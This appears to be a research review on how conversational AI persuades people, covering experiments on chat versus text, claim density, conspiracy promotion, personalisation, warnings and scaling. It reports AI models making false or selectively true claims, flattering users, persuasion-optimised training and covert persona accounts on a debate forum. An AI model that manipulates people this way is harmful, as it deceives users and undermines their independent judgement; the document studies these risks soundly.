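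The American experiments were too small to establish that explanation. If the 3,700 participants were split evenly, each group in each experiment had about 370 people. If answers varied as much as they did in the British study, the difference between two groups of that size would have a margin of error of about 2 points either way. If conversation were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than text in America, its lead on shifts of 2.5 to 4 points would be one or two points, which these experiments could easily have missed. The British paper contrasts its result with "recent smaller-scale studies", including the American one.

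The topics may also matter. Most Americans have heard the arguments about border security many times, so six turns with a chatbot can add little to a good paragraph. Many of the 707 British issues were less familiar.

### Why the meta-analysis does not settle it

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found no significant difference between one-shot messages and interactive conversations, which seems to conflict with the British result.

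But each of the paper's 12 results is the difference between an AI's persuasiveness and a human's. That difference averaged 0.02 SD, or practically nothing. The test of format checks whether the AI's advantage over humans is larger in conversation than in one-shot messages. Suppose a text moves people by 6 points whether an AI or a human wrote it, and a conversation moves them by 9 points with either. The AI's advantage is zero in both formats, so the test would find no difference, even though conversation is 50% more persuasive than text.

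The test also compared only eight one-shot results with four interactive ones. (The paper's own list of studies has seven and five.) One-shot messages came out 0.048 SD lower, with an interval from 0.200 lower to 0.101 higher. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for both the model and the subject, the gap grew to 0.494 SD in favour of conversation and became significant. They warn that this calculation may fit quirks of the twelve results rather than a general pattern. The warning is well founded, because only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, and its conversations were about politics while its one-shot messages were about health. Every GPT-3 result came from a one-shot message, and every result for Claude, Anthropic's model, came from a conversation.

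To learn whether conversation helps an AI more than it helps a person, researchers need to vary both the format and the persuader in one experiment. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) does this. Participants either read paragraphs or held a live discussion on Telegram, and their partner was either a human or a bot. But the partners wrote the paragraphs in advance, so the paragraphs could not match whatever came up in the live discussions.

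### Voters and video advertisements

Campaigns buy advertisements and rarely choose between a chatbot and a 200-word essay. Lin and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with advertisements in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*). Before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, they had voters talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

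In the United States, likely Trump voters who talked with a model supporting Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who had opposed the model's candidate moved by about 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. The small effect Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found is equivalent to just over 1 point on the same scale.

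The advertisements, however, were tested in other experiments, during other elections. Unlike the conversations, a typical advertisement lasts 30 seconds, uses pictures and music, and comes openly from a campaign. The finding is good evidence that completing a conversation persuades a voter more than seeing an advertisement does, but it doesn't show whether several minutes of reading about Harris would have had the same effect.

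### Replies or sheer quantity?

The British experiments have a milder form of the same weakness. Most adults can read 200 words in about a minute, while the conversations took nine minutes. People who talked with the AI spent some of that time typing, but they still received several messages, while the readers received one. They also had to put their objections into words, which may change a person's mind regardless of how the AI replies.

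Conversations with more checkable claims tended to persuade better, but extra claims probably don't explain all of conversation's 2.94-point lead over text. Across the strategies in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, each additional claim went with a rise of 0.30 points. At that rate, a conversation would need about ten more claims than the text to produce the lead, but the average conversation contained only five or six in total. This is a rough check because the strategies also differed in other ways and the paper doesn't report how many claims the texts contained.

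The extra time is partly a flaw in the comparison, but it may also be part of how a chatbot persuades. Few people would voluntarily read for nine minutes about the tax treatment of private schools, yet many participants chose to keep talking about such subjects after they had earned their money. If the replies keep people interested, cutting every conversation to 200 words would remove part of the chatbot's effect. A study that predicts this effect should therefore include the extra time, while one that tests whether a chatbot works by a different process from a book has to exclude it.

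### The missing trial

Researchers could remove them by giving readers the conversation itself. Suppose Ruth talks with the chatbot about the road charge and raises her hospital trips. Other residents, chosen at random, then receive the same material in other forms.

| Who | What they receive | What they miss, compared with Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A live conversation | Nothing |
| A reader who shares her worry | The full transcript of her conversation | Taking part |
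| A reader with a different worry | The same transcript | Taking part, and answers to their own worry |
| An essay reader | The chatbot's side as continuous prose, with every claim kept | Taking part, answers to their own worry, and the form of a dialogue |
| A reader of a short text | 200 words in favour of the charge | All of these, and most of the material |

A control group would chat about gardening, as before. If the essay readers changed their views as much as the talkers, the chatbot's lead would come from quantity, and a long enough, well-informed article could match it. If transcripts worked only for readers who shared Ruth's worry, the advantage would come from answering the right objection. If even those readers changed their views less than the talkers, something about taking part would explain the gap, such as having to state a view or feeling heard.

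Time is hard to match because Ruth spends part of her nine minutes typing, so a reader will finish her transcript sooner. Researchers could show the transcript at the pace of the original conversation, which would equalise the time but might bore readers. They could also let readers go at their own speed and accept the difference. Trying both would be sensible.

No published trial seems to have used whole transcripts. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It took five arguments for recycling and five for public transport, each with a supporting fact, and presented one set to each participant as an essay, a chat or a text-based game. Participants could not end the chat normally until all five facts had come up. Afterwards, 11 of the 14 people who chatted said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 4 of the 14 who read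 the essay. But only 4 people in each of these groups said they were now more likely to act.

With 14 people in a group, this result is a hint at most. The groups also spent different amounts of time on the same facts, since a chat could last up to 25 minutes. A more serious problem is that Alavi and colleagues asked people whether they had changed instead of comparing their ratings before and after. Their own results show that such self-reports can be wrong. People who played the game thought they had learned less than the essay readers did, but scored higher on a quiz the next day. Participants who enjoyed a chat may likewise overestimate its effect on them.

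*Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* describes an experiment in which two groups spent the same time on the same number of words about vaccines, but only one group could choose which information to view. Choosing among prepared answers is much simpler than holding a conversation, but matching time and length would also work in a study comparing AI conversation with reading.

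Given the spread of answers in the British study, the full trial would need about 340 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap between talkers and readers. Detecting a one-point gap would take about 3,100 per group, which is well within the size of experiments already run. Researchers should question everyone again after a month, since that is when the earlier lead disappeared.

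Adding a group that reads a book chapter would bring the comparison closer to older media. A 200-word text is shorter than most newspaper columns, so the existing experiments provide little evidence about books. A good chapter on road pricing, by an author who had spent years on the subject, might take 20 minutes to read and contain far more evidence than any of these conversations. Ruth would find nothing in it about her father's hospital, and she might well stop reading. Researchers could use ordinary methods to test whether the chapter, if she finished it, would change her mind more than the chatbot did.

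## Why do conversations with AI persuade?

The best-supported explanation is that a chatbot gives people many factual claims in a short time, and people struggle to tell which are false. Knowing a user's age or politics makes it only a little more persuasive. People's attitude to the chatbot also matters, since they may argue back less with a machine, and a short warning can remove much of the effect. A long article could supply as many claims and a radio presenter can sound as friendly, but neither could have answered Ruth's objection about the forms. No experiment has yet isolated how much such answers add to persuasion.

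### More claims, more persuasion

Concentrating on facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies tested in the British experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. It shifted people's views by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods from research on human persuasion did worse than that instruction: appealing to the listener's moral values, and encouraging people to talk about their experiences, as some canvassers do.

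Researchers counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, a measure they call information density, and found that persuasion rose by about 0.30 points with each extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Information density accounts for 44% of the differences in persuasion between all the study's conditions, and for 75% among the models that commercial developers had already trained for conversation.

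These are only associations, since an instruction to use facts might also make replies longer or better organised. The correlation between claims and persuasion averaged 0.77, but with only eight strategies to compare, the interval around it runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Still, Lin and colleagues found much the same in their election experiments, where the models relied on relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques.

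### A contest with expert persuaders

If chatbots persuade mainly by making more claims, they should beat people who argue well but type slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments, comprising 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They did not tell these people whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to world champion debaters, and most competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

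| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week ahead | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of topics and 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
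| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. (AI's 4.1-point lead comes from an analysis that puts its lead over the uncoached debaters at 6.0 points, so coaching narrowed the gap more than the table suggests.)

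Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and response speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Listeners rated the strength of the AI's arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100, and they rated how well they felt understood about 7 points lower.

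This is better evidence than the count of claims in the British study because the researchers assigned the limit at random. But the limit changed both length and delay, so we can't tell whether people missed the extra material or disliked the wait. People didn't cut their conversations with the slowed AI short. These averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the fast AI.

The number of claims predicts persuasion very well across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, but doesn't fully explain it. The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 claims, so they must have made only four or five per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made 12. Perhaps they chose their claims better. Extra claims also seem to bring diminishing returns. The slowed AI made about 25 fewer claims and was 4.2 points less persuasive, a loss of 0.17 points per claim, which is little more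 than half the slope in the British study.

It is still unclear why more claims should persuade people more. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one thing the listener cares about. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Ruth needed only one fact, the exemption for hospital trips, so the second explanation seems to fit her case best.

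Human persuaders did not make up for a lack of claims with warmth. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or open questions. These conversations were 6.0 points less persuasive than AI, and no more persuasive than those in which humans relied on facts. All the conversations were typed and between strangers, however, so a canvasser on the doorstep or a friend might do much better.

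The kind of facts an AI uses can matter as well as how many it uses. In the last experiment, an AI competed with professional fundraisers to persuade people to donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. Earlier research had found that conversations dense with information did less to make people act, so the researchers told the model to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve. The AI raised giving by 21.3 pence per person, while the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

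### When the claims are false

Instructing the models to use facts made their claims less accurate. In the British study, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. One plausible reason is that a model pressed for more and more evidence runs out of reliable evidence to give.

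The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it was no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The stronger evidence is that they found no sign that false claims increased persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims in each condition.

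False claims don't seem to make listeners much more suspicious of a persuader either. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. A commentary quoted by Nature Asia notes that this happened despite explicit instructions to be truthful.

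Conspiracy theories are a harder test because most of the facts support one side. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each of them found convincing. Their belief fell by about 20%. This suggested that facts can change believers' minds, but it left open whether the same method could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

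In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the arguments as stronger, and reported learning more new information, than those who heard the case against.

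In a further experiment, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its pro-conspiracy claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Its effect when promoting conspiracies fell by almost two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them hardly changed, at 11.0 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Even when it did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% of what it had been without the instruction to be truthful.

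This differs from the British finding that false claims did not make a model more persuasive, probably because the topics were different. Most policy questions have respectable true arguments on both sides, so a model can persuade without making things up. But an automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' conspiracy theories as false, and far fewer true facts are available to defend a false theory.

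But in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy still rose by 5.1 points. A model can mislead with true statements by picking the suggestive ones and leaving out their context, which psychologists call paltering, so a fact-checker checking each line might find nothing to correct.

Newer models differed widely when the researchers allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14.0 points. How well models persuade people of falsehoods therefore depends partly on what developers build them to do.

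Truth had some advantages even when the AI was not told to be accurate. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. Conversations promoting a conspiracy also did little to make people willing to post in support of it. These results are encouraging, but Ruth would get no such correction about her exemption. In the experiment, the correction came straight after the deception, from researchers who knew exactly what the AI had told each person.

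### What the AI knows about the person

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that using personal data added only 0.43 points on average to a base persuasive effect of 8.5 points, though many people worry that AI will persuade by exploiting such data. The figure covers three methods: showing models people's starting opinions and reasons, training some models further on conversations labelled with details such as age, gender and party, and having a separate model use the same details to pick the most promising of several draft replies.

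Personalisation can help only if different people respond to different arguments. If a fact about air quality changes the views of a young Labour voter and an elderly Conservative by about the same amount, knowing which of them is reading helps little. The paper takes its result as a sign that people's responses are fairly alike.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) found in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in online debates, especially when it had personal information about the other debater. Their study compared an AI with people, while the British study compared AI with and without personal information, so the two results don't directly conflict. FBK Magazine, published by the institute of one of Salvi's co-authors, attributes the AI's success mainly to better arguments.

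The 0.43-point figure measures how much a profile adds, not how much adapting to the user adds, because even a model without a profile could read what people wrote. A chatbot that knows nothing about Ruth learns about her father when she mentions him, and after that, her age and party may add little. The 2024 conspiracy study doesn't show how much such adaptation matters either, because it didn't compare answers to each believer's own evidence with a standard rebuttal.

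### Arguing back

People can resist persuasion in a conversation by arguing back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on whether they do this less with a machine. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking with an AI and others with a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people see no point in trying to convince an AI because they think its position is fixed.

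Other evidence is mixed. Esther Boissin and colleagues, in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), found that an AI was just as persuasive when they presented it as an expert, implying a human. They attribute the effect to the facts it supplied rather than to any special attitude people have towards AI. Their finding and Tomaino's could both be right if people are as reluctant to argue with an expert as with a machine. But *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved looked at its arguments more critically. Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how much weight to put on it.

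If Tomaino is right, chatbots are more like books than people in one way. Readers can't change an author's mind either, and the absorbed readers Green and Brock studied also seemed less inclined to object. It would be odd, though, that people still don't push back when a chatbot invites them to reply.

Knowing that a message comes from an AI can also make people less defensive, even without a conversation. Stanford University (2025) describes a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more open to messages they disagreed with when told that an AI had written them. The participants considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

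Tone has a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which 477 people asked one question of what they thought was a new health assistant. It gave them a wrong answer, telling some of them that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the answer more credible when the chatbot wrote more conversationally. A small icon warning of possible errors did not reduce their trust. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button to check the answer, and about half did so when checking was optional.

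Each person in that experiment sent a single message, so the result concerns a chatty style rather than a long exchange. In longer conversations, a chatbot can also please people by agreeing with them. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a comparison in which GPT-4 agreed with its partners more often than human persuaders did, and people found it more pleasant to talk to. GPT-4 also wrote four times as many sentences as the human persuaders, so the study can't show how much its pleasantness contributed to its persuasiveness.

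### What a warning changes

If AI persuades people partly because they are not wary of it, a warning should weaken the effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before GPT-4.1 tried to correct the misconception, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed, and saw a picture of its maker's chief executive with a politician from that party. Their views shifted 28% less than those of participants who saw no message. They also wrote and argued more, which suggests that they had not simply stopped listening.

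A more general warning also works. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 participants that developers or users can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may then present information selectively. They estimate that this reduced the change in people's political views by 48%, without significantly lowering their trust in AI in general. The percentage depends on how one averages across topics. In points, the reduction was 2.1 on a typical shift of 8.4, or about a quarter.

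To reduce a chatbot's influence, a warning has to disclose the chatbot's aim. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults in which one group saw a prominent label stating that the content came from an AI. European Union law has required a similar disclosure from chatbots since August 2026. The label made no difference, as views shifted by 13.1 points with it and 12.6 without it. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking with an AI. A second group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, and their views shifted by only 6.3 points. They reported more counterarguing, although they did not leave the conversation any sooner.

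Warnings don't always work. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels describing an AI's tendency to flatter users changed what people thought of it, but people followed its advice about as readily as before. One reason may be that flattery gives people nothing to argue against, whereas a warning about politics alerts them to an attack on their own opinion. Warnings can also fail when people shop. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and two colleagues told shoppers that a chatbot would promote some products and marked those products as sponsored. The researchers suspect that people noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments.

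Even when warnings reduce persuasion, half or more of the effect usually remains. According to Nature Asia, the voters studied by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and many still changed their views. Being off guard can therefore explain only part of the persuasion. Being off guard also isn't specific to AI, since the research on forewarning that Orchinik and Rand drew on dates back to the 1970s.

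### What needs a partner that replies

| Mechanism | Can books and broadcasts use it? | What a reply adds |
|---|---|---|
| Many factual claims | Yes, and a book can hold far more | Claims chosen to fit the last objection |
| Rapid delivery | Print can, but speech is slower | No wait between question and answer |
| False or selectively true claims | Yes | An invention that settles a particular doubt |
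| A profile of the audience | Roughly, by aiming at a type of reader or viewer | Details the user reveals along the way |
| Friendly tone | Yes | Agreement with what the user has just said |
| Less arguing back | Yes, as with absorbed readers | Possibly nothing, since the user could object but doesn't |
| Defending a claim under challenge | Only against objections the author foresaw | The whole mechanism |

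The amount of text an AI writes in a conversation looks less special when compared with print. At 294 words a message and about 6.5 turns, the AI in the expert contest wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, which a writer could match with a long newspaper article prepared in advance.

Replying to people may persuade them beyond the effect of the amount of text. The slowed AI wrote only about 350 words per conversation and still moved people by nearly 10 points, while the 200-word texts in the British study moved readers by 6 to 7. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models and topics differed and the conversations also had more text. A trial that gave readers and talkers the same material would be a better test.

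The clearest difference between a conversation with AI and a fixed text is that the AI can defend a claim when a user challenges it. An MIT Sloan article describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who questioned a language model's answer to a business problem. The model defended its original answer more strongly as they challenged it more. A reader who doubts a claim in a book can look it up elsewhere without getting further arguments from the book. When the consultants tried to check the model's answer by questioning the model, they got more reasons to accept it. The article therefore advises companies to have employees check such answers outside the chat.

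## Do more capable models influence people more?

Models trained with more computing power persuade people better, by about one and a half percentage points for each tenfold increase. Changing how developers teach a model to converse after its initial training can add more than that. No experiment has found a sudden jump from one generation of models to the next, but the experiments differ so much that they could have missed one.

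"Capability" covers several things that can improve separately. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, and the amount of calculation this takes, called training compute, is a common measure of a model's scale. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves in conversation. The finished product may also reply faster, remember earlier conversations, speak aloud, or act for the user, for instance by filling in an application form. A company could add any of these features without making the model better at reasoning. Nearly all the evidence on persuasion concerns training compute and post-training.

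### What more compute adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compares models whose training compute differs by a factor of about 60,000. Across all the models, persuasion rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Many were open models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers gave these the same conversational training, based on 100,000 example dialogues, so differences between them should mostly reflect scale. Among these models, persuasion rose by 1.83 points per tenfold increase. Among the models that companies had post-trained themselves, it rose by only 0.32 points, which chance could easily explain.

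Because the gain is the same for every tenfold increase, we can estimate how persuasive a larger model would be:

**effect of the larger model = effect of the current model + 1.59 × log₁₀(how many times more compute)**

Each tenfold increase in compute would add about 1.6 points to a model's effect on people. A model that now moves people by 10 points would move them by about 11.6 points with ten times the compute and 13.2 with a hundred times. Each extra point would require multiplying the compute by about four.

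| Models used to draw the line | Gain from 10 times the compute | Gain from 100 times | 95% interval for 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.6 pp | 3.2 pp | 2.1 to 4.3 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.8 pp | 3.7 pp | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Models post-trained by their developers | 0.3 pp | 0.6 pp | −2.4 to 3.7 |

These projections assume that the line continues beyond the largest model tested. They also depend on outside estimates of compute, because companies keep the real figures secret. The estimate for GPT-4.5, for instance, is based on remarks by industry insiders that it took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. The projections also assume that post-training stays the same, although companies usually change it with every release.

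Within the range tested, a flexible curve predicted the results no better than a straight line, so the results showed no sign of a sudden jump or a plateau. The evidence is weakest for the most advanced models, which matter most here. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that helped run the study, states in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that persuasiveness increases with scale for both open and commercial models. The results don't establish this for commercial models, because they are compatible with a gain as large as the open models' or no gain.

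### Two versions of the same model

OpenAI released one version of GPT-4o in August 2024 and another in March 2025. The researchers treat them as equal in scale and attribute the difference between them to post-training. The older version moved people by 8.62 points and the newer one by 11.76. In a direct comparison, the newer version led by 3.50 points. It also moved people more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok 3 (9.05), which are both probably much larger.

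At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much to gain 3.50 points from scale alone. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* (2025) therefore concludes that post-training matters more than scale. A hundredfold increase might produce a similar gain, though, since 3.50 lies well within the interval for that projection. Even so, a company can change its post-training in months, much faster than anyone could buy a hundred times the compute.

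Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, or whether it meant to make the model more persuasive. The newer version's claims were also 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o as a "reward model" that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasiveness of the open models by 2.32 points on average. One of them, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), went from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

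The same method added only 0.63 points to the companies' own models. The researchers suggest that these models produce more consistent drafts, so the reward model has less to choose from. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

A smaller experiment, by contrast, found that training a model to imitate persuasive writing made it more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Texts from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on persuasive writing changed attitudes by 0.30 SD more than texts from the same model before that training. Further training to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added only 0.03 SD.

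These results don't necessarily conflict with the British ones. Imitation may help a model write a single text but not hold a conversation, and choosing among finished drafts is different from changing the model. With about 167 people in each group, Dalmiere and colleagues could also have missed a gain of 0.2 SD from the last stage. Their GPT-4 texts did no better than a neutral text, which is unusual in this research and a reason to be careful with the other figures.

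If a small model can gain three points this way, persuasion doesn't require access to the largest models. A campaign could run an 8-billion-parameter model on its own computers, where the limits that companies place on their chatbots wouldn't apply.

### Why single messages levelled off

Earlier research had suggested that making models larger would soon stop making them more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages of 150 to 250 words on American policy issues and tested them on 25,982 adults. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the most advanced models, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, which was probably at least 40 times smaller.

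The straight-line estimate in that paper is rather steep. Persuasion rose by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of a model's parameter count, or about 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in parameters. But an S-shaped curve fitted the results slightly better, with large gains among small models and very little after that. On that curve, a model ten times larger than the largest tested would gain less than 1 point, and one a hundred times larger would gain about 1.25 points.

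Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether features of the messages explained why larger models were more persuasive. Length, readability, and moral and emotional language did not reliably predict persuasion. The only useful predictor was whether a message made sense, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that often failed at this had no persuasive effect on average. After adjusting for this measure, the researchers found no significant effect of model size. The largest models already had the maximum score on it.

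The closest thing to a break in any of the scaling results comes at the point where models become able to write a coherent argument. Today's best models are far above that point.

A conversation gives a stronger model more chances to use its ability. For example, answering a user's complaint about the forms for a road charge requires knowing something about those forms, while writing 200 sensible words about the charge is easy. Scale therefore plausibly helps more in conversation, as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* suggests, but confirming this would require testing both formats across the same range of models. In the British experiments, conversation's advantage over text was too similar for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to show a trend.

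### Newer models side by side

The British experiments ended in May 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models, similar to or later than the British ones, on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The study measured the share of people who took the side the chatbot argued for, so its results, in percentage points, aren't comparable with shifts on a 0-to-100 scale.

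Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. An earlier experiment, with Claude 3.5, had found no significant difference between chatbots and human campaigning. In August, chatbots raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, chatbots moved people by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a human advertisement. Chen and colleagues adapted the 5.9 figure from the earlier experiment because a fault had left their own video blank.

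That may be right, but the comparison with advertisements can't establish it, because the typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, far more than anyone can say in a one-minute video. Showing that models have improved requires comparing old and new models under the same conditions.

The November experiment introduced newer models but also changed the task. The chatbot always argued against the person's existing view, whereas in August it had argued the same side of each issue to everyone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 18.7 points, almost the same as its predecessor's August average of 19.2 across the two issues, so Claude seems not to have become more persuasive.

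Grok 4 took part in both experiments, which allows a rough correction for the differences between them. Its average effect fell from 15.8 points to 11.8, although it was nominally the same model, so the new design probably made persuasion harder. Relative to Grok 4, the newer models appear more persuasive than their predecessors. Claude's lead over it grew from 3.4 points to 6.9, and Gemini's from 1.8 to 2.9. GPT-4.1 had been 0.4 points behind Grok 4, while GPT-5 was 3.8 ahead. These changes hint at a gain of one to four points per generation, but the margins of error are about as large, and some models may have been better suited to the new task.

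The ranking also depended on the instructions. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half used the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments, which was to concentrate on facts.

| Model (November 2025) | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
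| Grok 4 | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

GPT-5 came first with one instruction and last with the other. Individual figures in the table are imprecise, with standard errors of two to five points, but in August GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the instruction to use facts. So a trial that gives every model the same instruction partly measures how well that instruction suits each model.

This result also complicates the explanation that chatbots persuade by supplying facts. Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations and found that citing sources and numbers was associated with almost no extra change in attitude. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with the largest change, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain instruction. But chatbots may suggest actions mainly to people who have already been persuaded, so the suggestions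 may not have caused the change.

The most recent large trial is the expert contest by Hackenburg and colleagues, which ended in May 2026 and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. No human trial of models released since then seems to have appeared. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thinks that it is hard to know how persuasive AI was even three months earlier, and that researchers understand its persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity.

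### From matching ordinary people to beating experts

In a few years, the typical finding in persuasion studies has gone from AI matching ordinary people to AI beating champion debaters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees "a clear trajectory" in these studies. Several things changed across them besides the models, so the results alone don't show a large gain in the models' ability.

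Hölbling and colleagues pooled studies that mostly measured single messages, and found AI and humans about equal. The expert contest used live conversations, gave the AI an instruction already known to work well, and let debaters choose the topics. Live typing also put the humans at a disadvantage, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, whereas a person writing a single message can spend hours on it. Part of AI's progress against humans may therefore come from the change to a format that suits AI.

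With models of the same generation, AI clearly won the contest at full speed and tied at human speed and length.

Linch also cites two tests of GPT-4o's persuasiveness. OpenAI had contractors compare its arguments with human replies from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and it ranked around the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich then covertly ran accounts on the forum itself, where GPT-4o ranked at the 98th percentile for changing minds. Some of the accounts used invented personal histories, including that of a trauma counsellor. Linch takes the higher ranking as a sign that ordinary experiments understate what models can do. It is some evidence for that, although contractors' ratings and changed minds are different measures.

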